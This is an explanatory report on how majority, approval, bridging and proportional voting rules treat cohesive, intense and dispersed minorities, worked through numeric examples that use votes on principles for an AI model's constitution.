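# How majority, bridging and proportional voting rules treat minority opinion groups

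## Opinion groups, votes on statements, and the example used throughout

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' opinions into one decision. One branch concerns votes on statements, in which many people read short statements on a topic and vote yes or no on each. A counting rule then picks one statement, or a list of them, as the result. The choice of rule matters most to minorities. With the same votes, one rule may give a minority no influence on the result, while another gives it part of the list or lets it block a statement.

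Polis is a well-known open-source web application for collecting such votes, described in detail by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) in *Polis*. Participants write statements and vote on other people's, one at a time, by choosing agree, disagree or pass. The votes form a table with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, observed that picking a few statements from this table is the same problem as electing a committee when each voter may tick any number of candidates, with statements as the candidates and the chosen list as the committee. This is useful because committee elections already have a large body of theory.

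An approval vote is one participant's yes or no on one statement, and participants may approve as many statements as they like. A group's approval rate for a statement is the share of its members who approve it. The list is the set of statements that the rule selects.

A ballot that records only approvals doesn't show whether a voter who withheld approval is opposed or indifferent. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) mentions a playground in Warsaw that won a public vote on how to spend part of the city's budget. Most votes of this kind give people no way to oppose a project, and residents of a large housing estate ended up protesting against the playground. In real votes, the table is also mostly empty. In the Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 statements, and the average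 participant voted on 10.57 of them, or about 5%, according to Halpern and colleagues.

This report's running example is a constitution for an AI model, a document of principles that a developer trains the model to follow. Candidate principles make good examples because people disagree about them. In the votes behind the public constitution in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, one statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had the support of both opinion groups that Polis found. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the groups also disagreed strongly on whether AI should put the needs of marginalized communities first.

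A list of principles that people have voted on is simpler than what developers now write. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the replacement as a holistic, 84-page document that explains the reasons behind its guidance. At a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain noted that Anthropic admits the text does not flow "from the governed", as a constitution in the legal sense would. Still, thousands of people can vote on short statements more easily than on 84 pages of argument.

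An opinion group, or cluster, is a set of participants who vote alike on most statements. An algorithm usually finds the groups from the votes alone, without knowing anyone's age, religion or party. A minority therefore appears as an opinion group only if its members vote alike on most statements. *Opinion Groups*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that develops Polis, acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect these groups.

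### Cohesive, intense and dispersed minorities

A cohesive minority is one whose members vote alike across many statements, so they appear as a cluster. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) defines a minority in this sense, as a small group whose preferences differ systematically from everyone else's. Under this definition, the group may or may not coincide with a racial, ethnic or religious one.

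An approval total does not show whether the people who withheld approval form a cohesive group. Suppose 30 out of 100 people say no to a statement. The total is 70 whether they are individuals who mildly dislike it and agree about nothing else or a bloc whose members all rank it near the bottom. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* against rules based on each option's approval total. They hold that the bloc has a claim to protection that the scattered objectors lack.

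An intense minority has more at stake per person than the majority has. Intensity and cohesion are easy to run together, and an example from Casella and colleagues pulls them apart. A group of 55 people wants to pass three proposals, and a group of 45 wants to stop all three. What each person gains from getting their way differs by proposal:

| Proposal | Gain to each of the 55 if it passes | Gain to each of the 45 if it fails |
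|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The 45 are equally cohesive on every proposal, but they are an intense minority only on proposal 3, where they stand to gain 135 units in total (45 × 3) against the majority's 55. On proposal 1, the majority cares more. A yes-or-no ballot doesn't record these differences, because a vote from someone who would gain 3 looks the same as a vote from someone who would gain 1.

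A dispersed minority consists of people who share one concern but otherwise vote with different larger groups. For example, blind people who use screen readers might all want an AI model to write answers that work with them, but disagree about everything else on the ballot. Each person would then vote on most statements like the larger group they belong to, so a clustering algorithm would be unlikely to put them together.

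American constitutional law has an older version of this contrast. In a footnote to the *Carolene Products* case of 1938, the Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might call for closer judicial scrutiny of legislation. Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, replied that this formula mostly picks out the wrong groups. Of two minorities that each make up 12% of the population, one might be concentrated in its own community and the other spread evenly through society. The concentrated group has churches, businesses and unions through which to reach its members, leaders they already trust, and ways of shaming those who do not contribute. The scattered group has to build all of these from nothing. Ackerman concluded that "anonymous and diffuse" groups usually do worse in a politics of lobbying and bargaining.

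That argument is about organizing, and voting on statements requires much less of it, so the conclusion does not directly apply here. But a counting rule that protects people by cluster could similarly fail to protect anyone who has no cluster of their own.

### Losing once and losing every time

Losing a vote is not in itself an injustice. Under what Ackerman calls the principle of minority acquiescence, minorities are supposed to lose in a democracy, even when they badly want to win and think the majority deeply wrong. Any rule that can select a statement over someone's objection will produce losers, so a complaint about the rule needs a reason beyond having lost.

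Repetition usually supplies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a persistent minority as one that always loses votes, and traces the problem to societies that divide into unified blocs. In the example of the 55 and the 45, majority rule passes all three proposals. It would keep favoring the 55 over a million proposals, as Casella and colleagues point out, and the results would be the same if the 45 had no votes.

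The majority in such a society may try to treat the minority well, but by an idea of good treatment that the minority may never share. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes persistent losing from the tyranny of the majority. It also reports the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that being in a persistent minority publicly marks people as inferiors and so weakens the authority of the decisions over them. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that numbers are a source of power, so members of a persistent minority have less power even under strict majority rule.

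Neither argument settles how often a minority ought to win. Ackerman is skeptical of quickly concluding that minorities have a right to win sometimes because they can expect to. But any such right would have to depend on the group's size. Ackerman compares black Americans, then about 12% of the population, with Jehovah's Witnesses, whom the essay puts at 0.5% of an imagined constituency. Even without any unfair obstacles, the Witnesses could not reasonably expect to win nearly as often. In *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond*, Aziz (2018) states the same idea more bluntly for committee elections, as the rule that a bigger group should have more representation.

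The distinction applies slightly differently to votes on statements. When a rule picks a single statement, a minority can lose only once, and that loss is little evidence of how the rule treats minorities. Picking a list of ten statements is closer to making ten decisions in one count, so a group that approves of nothing on the list has in effect lost ten times.

### Blocking what one rejects, and sharing in what one wants

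A minority may want a rule to keep statements it rejects off the list, or to include some of the statements it favors. A rule can do either one without doing the other.

Kraiczy and colleagues show this with an example in which 100 voters fill ten seats from 27 candidates. A majority of 60 voters approves 17 of the candidates. The other 40 voters approve the remaining ten, oppose seven of the majority's 17, and are neutral on the majority's other ten. If those last ten win, the majority approves every winner and the minority opposes none of them, but the minority has no representative it approves. The minority could instead get four of the candidates it approves, in line with its 40% of the votes, while the other six seats go to candidates it opposes.

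People disagree about whether a group's success in blocking candidates should count against the seats it receives, and Kraiczy and colleagues work out both positions. In the first, keeping out a candidate one opposes is worth as much as electing a candidate one likes, so a group that has used its influence to block candidates may get fewer than four seats. In the second, everyone deserves representatives regardless of what they have blocked, so the group is still entitled to four. The positions rest on different ideas of what a vote against something is for, and the mathematics doesn't show which is right.

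Dong and colleagues ask which options a society should consent to. They fix no number of winners, so every option may pass, or none. With no limited places to divide into shares, minorities can be protected only through blocking, which means that a coalition can rule out some portion of the options whatever the other voters do.

A minority has reason to want some power to block principles in an AI constitution, because each principle shapes the model's answers to everyone, including the people who voted against it. If the list has room for only ten principles, the minority also has reason to care about its share of them, because each principle included keeps another out.

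### Three families of rules

Majority rule passes a statement if more than half of all participants approve it, and approval voting gives the places on the list to the statements with the most approvals. Both depend only on total approvals. Bridging rules compare approval rates between groups and rank statements by their support across groups that usually disagree. Proportional rules give a group influence over the list in proportion to its size, either as a share of the places or as a limited right to block.

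### The shared example

The rules are easier to compare on the same votes, so this report uses one example throughout. It has 100 voters, 70 in group A and 30 in group B, and each rule chooses ten of 21 statements.

| Statements | How many | Approvals in A (70 voters) | Approvals in B (30 voters) | Total approvals for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-statements | 10 | 70 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 70 |
| B-statements | 10 | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) | 30 |
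| Compromise statement | 1 | 40 (57%) | 20 (67%) | 60 |

The percentages are approval rates. The A-statements could be principles that favor the common good, and the B-statements principles that favor individual liberty. A compromise could be that the model should set out both sides. Each group has enough statements of its own to fill the whole list.

Members of the same group disagree only about the compromise statement. All 70 voters in group A approve their group's ten statements, and 40 of them also approve the compromise. All 30 voters in group B approve their group's ten statements, and 20 of them also approve the compromise. Nobody approves only the compromise, and 40 of the 100 voters do not approve it. Without it, the votes would form what Aziz calls a polarised profile, in which members of a group approve exactly the same statements and different groups approve no statements in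 common.

The example is tidier than any real vote because everyone has voted on every statement and the two groups are visible without an algorithm. The table also does not show whether members of B strongly oppose the A-statements or simply have no use for them, so any question about blocking requires an assumption about which is true. The example includes only a cohesive minority, group B. Making B an intense minority as well would require numbers for what each voter has at stake, as in the case of the 55 and the 45. Showing a dispersed minority would require another row, for a statement whose few supporters come from both groups.

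## Majority rule and approval voting, and when a coherent minority loses every time

Majority rule decides between two options, such as passing or rejecting a statement. With three or more options, people can still apply majority rule by comparing them two at a time. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups to agree on, uses this method to choose among its drafts.

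Approval voting fills the whole list at once with the statements that the most people approve, and sets no threshold for a statement to pass. Whether a statement gets on depends on how many others are more popular, so one that 80% of people approve can miss the list and one that 20% approve can make it.

### The result on the shared example

The ten A-statements fill the whole list because they get 70 approvals each, while the compromise gets 60 and each B-statement gets 30. The 30% of voters in B approve of nothing on the list, although everyone in A approves of all of it.

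Majority rule on each statement separately would have passed eleven statements, including the compromise, which 60 of the 100 voters approve. The compromise misses the list only because there are ten places. If it replaced one A-statement, 20 members of B would get a statement they approve and 30 members of A would lose one of their ten. The other 40 members of A would lose nothing, since they approve the compromise too. Under approval voting, this swap is a net loss of ten approvals, from 700 to 690 across the list. The total doesn't reflect that the people who would gain currently have no statement they approve, while those who would lose one would still have nine.

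B would do only slightly better if it were larger. If approval rates in both groups stayed the same but A had 60 voters or fewer, the compromise would overtake the A-statements and take one place. A would still take the other nine, even with 51 voters against B's 49.

A also needs enough statements to win every place. If it had only six, the list would contain those six, the compromise and three B-statements. Where participants write the statements, as in Polis, a majority that keeps writing can fill a list of any length.

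### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave a famous argument for majority rule: it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets a short set of conditions. Hansen (2009), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, writes each person's preference between options x and y as 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for indifference. The group's decision takes one of the same three values, with 0 for a tie. The conditions are:

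- Decisiveness: every combination of votes leads to exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or already favors x, and one person moves toward x while nobody else changes, x wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal and everyone reverses their preference, the numbers are still equal, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality requires the result to reverse as well, so it must be a tie. If one indifferent person then decides to support x, x wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as more people join. The same reasoning works for y, so the rule must be majority rule.

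Any other rule violates at least one condition. Requiring two thirds to change a policy violates neutrality because it favors the existing policy. Even legislatures that use majority rule depart from the conditions when they break ties. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, note that the US Senate gives its presiding officer a casting vote, which violates anonymity, while the British House of Commons keeps the status quo, which violates neutrality.

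May's conditions apply to a single question, but choosing a list means deciding many at once. There are 352,716 ways to choose ten statements out of 21, and many rules for making that choice treat all voters and all statements alike. One such rule could divide the places among groups of like-minded voters in proportion to their numbers. It would give A seven places and B three without using voters' names or the content of the statements.

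May's theorem implies majority rule on every question only if we also assume that the answer to each question may depend only on the votes on that question. A rule that meets this requirement cannot take into account that the same people lost on the previous nine questions. The theorem does not address whether it should, which is a question about fairness over a series of decisions.

### The chance of being on the winning side

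Another argument for majority rule is based on what each person can expect to gain from it. Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked in 1969 how many people "must agree before a policy is imposed on the community". Suppose people must choose a voting rule before they know which questions will come up or which side they will take. Each person wants the highest possible chance that the result will match their own vote, a chance that Nakada and colleagues call responsiveness. Rae's answer was majority rule, and Michael Taylor proved it later that year.

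No voting rule can put more people on the winning side of a question than majority rule does. If k out of n people approve a statement, passing it puts k people on the winning side and rejecting it puts n − k there. Majority rule picks the outcome with the larger number.

Nakada and colleagues illustrate this with nine voters, comparing majority rule with a two-thirds rule, which requires six approvals. The two rules give different results only when exactly five people approve, in which case majority rule satisfies five people and the two-thirds rule satisfies four. If each voter decides by an independent coin toss, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is about 64% under majority rule and 61% under the two-thirds rule.

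Majority rule maximizes the sum of everyone's chances of getting their way, and therefore the average, under any pattern of votes, including voting in blocs. But the average matches each person's own chance only if everyone is equally likely to be in the majority, and in the shared example they are not.

Suppose ten statements each have 70 supporters out of 100 voters. If each statement's supporters were drawn separately at random, each voter would have a 70% chance of being on the winning side each time, and the chance that a given voter loses all ten would be about six in a million. In the shared example, the same 70 people support all ten statements. The average win rate is still 70%, but the other 30 people lose every time.

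A person who doesn't know which group they will belong to could still choose majority rule here. With an equal chance of being any of the 100 voters, they would win 70% of the contests on average. If A decided seven of the ten contests and B decided three, that average would fall to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but B's voters would no longer lose every contest. Rae's argument supports majority rule for people who care only about average success, but someone who wants to avoid the worst position has a reason to prefer sharing the decisions.

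Giving B's votes more weight would not make the two groups share the wins either. B's 30 voters could outvote A's 70 only if each B vote counted for more than 2⅓ A votes, and B would then win all ten contests. As long as both groups vote as blocs and the weights stay fixed, one group wins every contest.

Nakada and colleagues propose that a voting rule should, at minimum, put at least one person on the winning side more than half the time under every possible pattern of preferences. With an odd number of voters, simple majority rule is the only deterministic rule that treats voters identically and meets this requirement. The requirement does not protect groups like B, because it is met even if the only person who wins more than half the time belongs to the majority.

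### The persistent-minority objection

The legal scholar Lani Guinier questioned majority rule in cases where the same people are always in the majority. Guinier, in *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, describes one assumption behind winner-take-all majority rule as "virtual or vicarious representation". The idea is that people on the winning side share some interests with the losers and will look after those interests whatever their politics. Together with Abizadeh's work on the power of numbers, this leads to an objection with four steps:

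1. Losers have reason to accept a majority decision if they have a fair prospect of winning other votes, or if the winners will look after their interests.
2. When one bloc has a majority on every question, the other bloc has no prospect of winning.
3. The losing bloc also cannot rely on the winners, who may want different things and do not need its votes.
4. Members of the losing bloc therefore have less political power than members of the winning bloc, even though all votes count the same, and a rule that leaves them in this position does not treat them as political equals.

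Guinier imagines a system in which the same group is the majority in every district. The other 49% are then represented only if the majority chooses to follow the golden rule. Some majorities do, but the minority has no way to make them.

The fourth step is more open to dispute. A member of A could reply that they are lucky so many people agree with them, which is different from being powerful. If one member of A turned against an A-statement, it would still pass by 69 votes to 31. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, a standard measure of voting power, supports this reply because it gives every voter in the example the same score. It calculates how often a person's vote would be decisive if everyone else voted independently, with both answers equally likely. That assumption leaves out the blocs that the objection is about.

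Abizadeh argues that this way of thinking about power is mistaken because it leaves out the power of numbers. On this view, majoritarianism conflicts with political equality, the value that is supposed to justify it. Abizadeh accepts that strict majority rule serves equality when equality is defined by a set of formal conditions, but argues that in real conditions equality can require formally unequal procedures, such as federalism.

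The disagreement is about what political equality means. If it means that a procedure gives every vote the same weight, May's anonymity condition secures it and B has no complaint about equality. If it means that people have similar power to bring about what they want, B's complaint is serious. Under either definition, the first three steps show that B has less reason to accept its losses than a group that loses only occasionally.

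In *Tests of Political Fairness*, Guinier wants proportionality and "the notion of taking turns" to be central to how people think about representation. One way of taking turns would be to let B decide three contests out of ten.

### The reply from shifting coalitions

Defenders of majority rule usually dispute the second step. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10 that a large republic would contain so many different interests that a lasting majority was unlikely to form. Miller's *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) connected this idea to the mathematics of voting. Political scientists had long thought that democracies were more stable when opponents on one question were allies on another. Social choice theorists had found that the same pattern made majority decisions unstable. Miller suggested that this instability might help keep the political system stable.

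The number of people who keep losing depends heavily on how much the divisions overlap. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, works this out for two questions. Suppose each has a 70% majority. If the same people are in the minority both times, 30% of voters lose on both questions. If views on the two questions are unrelated, only 9% lose twice (0.3 × 0.3). If the two minorities don't overlap, nobody loses twice.

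This can protect a minority, as an example with 100 voters in three groups shows. There are three statements, and each group approves two of them.

| Statement | Group C (40 voters) | Group D (35 voters) | Group E (25 voters) | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves | Approves | Rejects | 75 |
| 2 | Approves | Rejects | Approves | 65 |
| 3 | Rejects | Approves | Approves | 60 |

Under majority rule, all three statements pass, and each group gets its way on two of them. Group E does so even though it is smaller than group B in the shared example and its members vote just as uniformly. B loses because everyone outside it also votes as a bloc. A cohesive minority loses every time only if a majority opposes it on every question.

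Shifting coalitions can also help a minority when groups bargain. Suppose C, D and E must divide ten places on a list by majority vote, and any two groups form a majority but no group has one alone. If C and D agree to take five places each, E can offer D six and keep four. C, which now has nothing, can then offer E five. D can in turn offer C six. Every division gives one group a reason to propose a new deal and another group a reason to accept it.

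In a simple version of this, which social choice theorists call a cycle, a majority prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Miller proves that when there is a cycle, no voter can be a permanent loser, meaning one who is on the losing side of every comparison between two options. If there were such a voter, the majority's preferences would be the exact reverse of that voter's ranking. The reverse of a ranking is also a ranking, so it cannot contain a cycle.

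McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system because it maximizes people's ability to overturn a result they dislike. Under majority rule, dissatisfied people need just over half of the voters on their side to change a result. A higher threshold can only make this harder, since any coalition large enough to meet it would also be large enough under majority rule. A threshold below half would allow two contradictory decisions to pass.

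The three-group example supports this argument. If a statement needed two thirds of the votes, only statement 1 would pass. E usually wins without this seemingly protective requirement, but with it E would lose on all three statements, because it rejects statement 1 and approves the two that fail. C and D would still each get their way twice.

Higher thresholds do help minorities that mainly want to stop changes, but they hurt minorities that need changes. In the shared example, B could keep every A-statement off the list if each needed more than 70 approvals. The US Senate requires a supermajority to end debate on a bill, and opponents of civil rights used this requirement for decades to obstruct legislation. McGann's argument is therefore most convincing for people who don't know what policies will be in place or which minority they will belong to.

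### Where the reply fails

The reply does not help B, because the divisions in the shared example coincide. To form a new majority, B would have to win over at least 21 members of A. They all already approve all ten statements on the list, so B has nothing better to offer them, and a second vote would have the same result. McGann's comparison with other systems also helps B little, since a list with nothing B approves is already the worst result B can get.

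The compromise is the only statement on which voters do not divide along bloc lines. If each statement were decided separately by majority rule, the 20 members of B who approve the compromise would win once in 21 votes, and the other ten would lose every time. Under approval voting, no member of B would win at all, because the list is full before the compromise is reached.

The reply can also fail where divisions cross-cut, if statements compete for places. Suppose groups C, D and E vote on thirty statements, ten of each kind in the table. If every statement gets its own majority vote, all thirty pass, and each group approves of 20. But if approval voting fills only ten places, all ten go to the statements that C and D support, which have 75 approvals each. E approves of none of them, although it has a majority with C on ten of the statements and with D on another ten. E can't bargain for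 a better result, since C and D both approve of the whole list. Miller's and McGann's defence therefore works much better for majority rule on separate questions than for approval voting for a short list.

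## Bridging rules and the veto they give to each cluster

Approval voting leaves group B with nothing because it counts how many people approve a statement, regardless of their group. A bridging rule calculates each group's approval rate separately. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, set out the approach in a 2022 report, *Bridging-Based Ranking*. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the first ranking of this kind to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. Polis and Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social media site X, later adopted bridging rankings too.

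The designer of a bridging rule must decide how to define the groups and how to combine their approval rates. Polis identifies groups from how participants vote. Small and colleagues describe an algorithm that tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates the participants best. On Remesh, a platform for online dialogues that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, organizers usually specify the groups in advance, for example by age, religion or political party.

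### The product and minimum rules

Suppose a statement has an approval rate of a in group A and b in group B. The two best-known bridging rules score it as follows:

- Product rule (Polis): a × b
- Minimum rule (Remesh): whichever of a and b is smaller

With more groups, the product rule multiplies all the approval rates together, and the minimum rule takes the lowest of them.

The product is the chance that people picked at random, one from each group, would all approve the statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that Polis uses this score to counter the tyranny of the majority. A statement with 70–80% approval in every group should do better than one that a few large groups love and another group rejects. With three groups, for example, 75% approval in each gives a product of 0.42, while 100%, 100% and 10% give only 0.10.

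The minimum rule scores a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. This resembles an idea in moral philosophy, associated with John Rawls, that an arrangement should be judged by how it treats whoever is worst off. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) draws this comparison and notes that the rule "treats population groups as individuals".

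The two rules give these scores in the shared example:

| Statement | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each A-statement | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 57% | 67% | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Each B-statement | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The compromise came eleventh under approval voting and just missed the list. Under either bridging rule, it comes first.

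But the list has ten places, and the other 20 statements all score zero under both formulas. The remaining nine places could all go to A-statements, all to B-statements or to any mixture, depending on how the rule breaks ties. How these places are filled matters more to group B than the compromise does.

### How smoothing breaks the tie

Polis multiplies smoothed estimates of the groups' approval rates rather than the raw rates. It estimates each group's rate as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), a correction known as smoothing. A group that has not voted on a statement gets an estimate of 1/2, which avoids dividing by zero, and a group with only a few votes gets an estimate fairly close to 1/2. The correction matters less as more votes come in.

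With everyone voting, the smoothed scores in the shared example are:

- Compromise: 41/72 × 21/32 ≈ 0.374
- Each A-statement: 71/72 × 1/32 ≈ 0.031
- Each B-statement: 1/72 × 31/32 ≈ 0.013

The list therefore contains nine A-statements and the compromise, which replaces the tenth A-statement chosen under approval voting. Twenty members of B now approve one of the ten statements, and the other ten members still approve none.

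The larger group comes out ahead because it casts more votes. All 30 members of B rejected the A-statements, so the formula estimates B's approval rate as 1 in 32. All 70 members of A rejected the B-statements, which gives a lower estimate of 1 in 72. The estimate depends on the number of votes cast, which can differ from the size of the group. If only 20 members of A had voted on each statement, while all 30 members of B had, the B-statements would have scored higher, at about 0.044 against 0.030.

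Smoothing also reduces the effect of a group's opposition when few of its members have voted. If only two members have voted on a statement and both disagreed, the group's estimated approval rate is still 25%. It takes 18 unanimous votes against the statement to bring the estimate down to 5%. In the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, the average participant voted on about 5% of the statements. At that rate, a group of 30 would cast only one or two votes on a typical statement, and the score would barely reflect the group's united opposition.

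### When a cluster has a veto

A low score amounts to a veto only if a statement needs to reach some cut-off to pass. Call the cut-off t, and suppose that everyone outside a particular cluster approves the statement. All the other approval rates are then 100%, so the product and the minimum both equal the approval rate inside the cluster. The statement fails if this rate is below t. Opponents in the cluster can therefore block it once they make up more than 1 − t of the cluster's members. (An opponent here is anyone who votes but does not approve, and the calculation leaves out smoothing.)

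The table shows how many opponents this takes in the two groups of the shared example and in an imaginary cluster of five people.

| Cut-off | Group A (70 people) | Group B (30 people) | A cluster of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, 16 members of B can block a statement that the other 84 voters approve, while it takes 36 members of A to block one. Under majority rule, blocking a statement takes 50 opponents, who can come from either group.

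So people have more power to block a statement when their cluster is small and when their fellow opponents are in the same cluster. If 11 of the 16 opponents belonged to A and five to B, the approval rates would be 84% and 83%. The statement would then pass easily, with a minimum of 0.83 and a product of 0.70.

Under the product rule, the weaker a statement's support in one group, the fewer opponents it takes to block it in another. Suppose that only 40 of the 70 members of A approve a statement, as with the compromise. Four opponents in B can then block it even if the other 26 members approve, because 40/70 × 26/30 is about 0.495, which is below the 0.5 threshold. Under the minimum rule, B would still need 16 opponents.

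Without a cut-off, a cluster may have no veto. If the rule fills ten places with the ten highest scores, a group can keep a statement off the list only when at least ten others score higher. In the shared example, all 30 members of B reject the A-statements, but nine of these still get onto the list. If there were ten compromise statements with the same approval rates as the existing one, they would fill the list and keep out every statement that only one group wanted. Bridging rules protect a minority from statements it rejects when there is enough common ground to fill the list or when the rule may leave places empty.

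### How the number of clusters changes the score

Approval rates are at most 1, so multiplying by another one can't raise the product and usually lowers it. A statement that 80% of every cluster approves scores 0.64 with two clusters and only 0.33 with five:

| Number of clusters | Product if 80% of each cluster approves | Approval rate every cluster needs for a product of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 71% |
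| 3 | 0.51 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 87% |

The minimum would be 0.80 in every row. With the product rule, a fixed cut-off is therefore stricter in conversations where the algorithm finds more clusters. Taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product for two clusters, the cube root for three, and so on) would make the scores comparable without changing the ranking within a conversation.

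Splitting a group can change that ranking, though. Suppose one statement has 60% approval in A and 90% in B, while a second has 80% in A and 65% in B. With two groups, the first statement has the higher product of approval rates, 0.54 to 0.52. If the algorithm divides A into two clusters with the same approval rates as before, A's rate enters the product twice, and the second statement wins by 0.42 to 0.32, even though no votes have changed. The minimum rule prefers the second statement in both cases.

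Under either rule, splitting a cluster can create a new veto. Ten members of B reject the compromise. If an algorithm put them in their own cluster, the compromise would have an approval rate of zero there, and therefore a raw score of zero under both rules. Such a split is unlikely in the shared example because these ten people agree with the rest of B on the other 20 statements, but the boundaries are less obvious in real data. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

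### Two ideas of an even split

The product and minimum rules often identify the same statements as broadly supported, but they reward different patterns of approval. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues show this in *The Structure of Bridging* by fixing the total number of approvals and finding which distribution scores highest under each rule. Their example has groups of 70 and 30, the same sizes as A and B, and a statement with 60 approvals.

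| Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Approval rates | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The score under the minimum rule is highest when the two groups supply 42 and 18 approvals, which makes both approval rates 60%. If one group's rate were higher, the other's would have to be lower, and the minimum would fall. Blair and colleagues call this preference proportionality, because each group supplies approvals in proportion to its size.

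For a given number of approvals, the product rule gives its highest score when the two groups supply equal numbers of them. The product is the number of pairs of approvers with one person from each group, divided by the 2,100 such pairs there would be if everyone approved. There are 42 × 18 = 756 pairs in the upper row of the table and 30 × 30 = 900 in the lower one. Maximizing the product therefore maximizes the connections between people in different groups, which is why the paper calls this preference connectivity. If B is too small to provide half of the approvals, the product is highest when all of B approves. With 80 approvals, for example, the best split is 50 from A and 30 from B.

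Under the product rule, a statement can win with the support of everyone in a small group and less than half of a large one. The two rules also weight votes differently. The compromise has 40 approvers in A and 20 in B, which makes 800 pairs. One more approver in B would add 40 pairs, while one more in A would add only 20, so an extra vote from B counts twice as much under the product rule. Under the minimum rule, an extra vote from B would not change the score, because A has the lower approval rate, at 57%, and only more approval in A can raise the score.

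Blair and colleagues point out another oddity of the product rule. Suppose 30 people in each of two groups approve of a statement. The product of the approval rates is 0.43 if the groups have 70 and 30 members, and 0.36 if they have 50 each. Sixty people approve and 40 do not in both cases, but in the unequal case all 40 are in the larger group. One could defend the higher score by arguing that opposition from several groups is a worse sign than opposition from one. But someone who worries about large, united groups of dissatisfied people would want the unequal case to score lower. Blair and colleagues do not think the debate has a decisive resolution.

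### A scale from overall approval to the minimum rule

The minimum rule can rank a statement above another that has more overall support. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives the example of one statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve, and a second that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve. The minimum rule ranks the second higher because its lowest approval in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first. If the parties are equally large, the second statement has 32.5% approval overall and the first has 45%. The product rule also ranks the second higher, but by a narrower margin (0.105 to 0.08).

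Revel and Pénigaud also describe a more extreme case, with 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans. Each party agrees internally on everything, and one Democrat and one Republican agree with each other on a few issues. The statements these two share would count as bridging, although 198 of the 200 people don't support them. Smoothing prevents this result under the product rule because two approvals are too few to overcome it, but not many more are needed. In the shared example, a statement with eight approvals in A and eight in B would have a smoothed product of 0.035 and rank above every A-statement, each of which has 70 approvals.

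A designer who finds this excessive can choose something between overall approval and the minimum rule. Blair and colleagues propose a family of scores called weighted power means, which for groups A and B have the formula

(0.7 × aᵖ + 0.3 × bᵖ)^(1/p)

where 0.7 and 0.3 are the groups' shares of the voters. The number p sets how heavily the score penalizes differences between the groups. When p is 1, the formula gives the overall approval rate, and it doesn't matter which group the approvals come from. As p falls, the lower approval rate counts for more. At p = 0, where one can't divide by p, the score is defined as a^0.7 × b^0.3, and as p heads toward minus infinity, the score approaches the minimum.

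In the shared example, lowering p hardly affects the compromise but quickly reduces the scores of statements that only one group likes:

| p | Each A-statement | Compromise | Each B-statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overall approval) | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.599 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.598 | 0 |
| Minus infinity (minimum rule) | 0 | 0.571 | 0 |

The compromise overtakes the A-statements when p falls to about 0.70. In the Democrat and Republican example, with parties of equal size, the statement with 30% and 35% approval overtakes its rival only when p falls to about 0.25. A score with p = 0.5 would therefore rank the compromise first in the earlier example and still rank the more popular partisan statement above the less popular one in this example.

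The choice of p also determines how strong a veto each cluster has, so a designer can make the veto as weak or as strong as they like. With a cut-off of 0.5, B can block a statement that all of A approves only if p is below about 0.51, and even then B must be almost unanimous. At p = 0, blocking takes 28 of the 30 members of B or 44 of the 70 members of A. The minimum rule lowers these numbers to 16 and 36.

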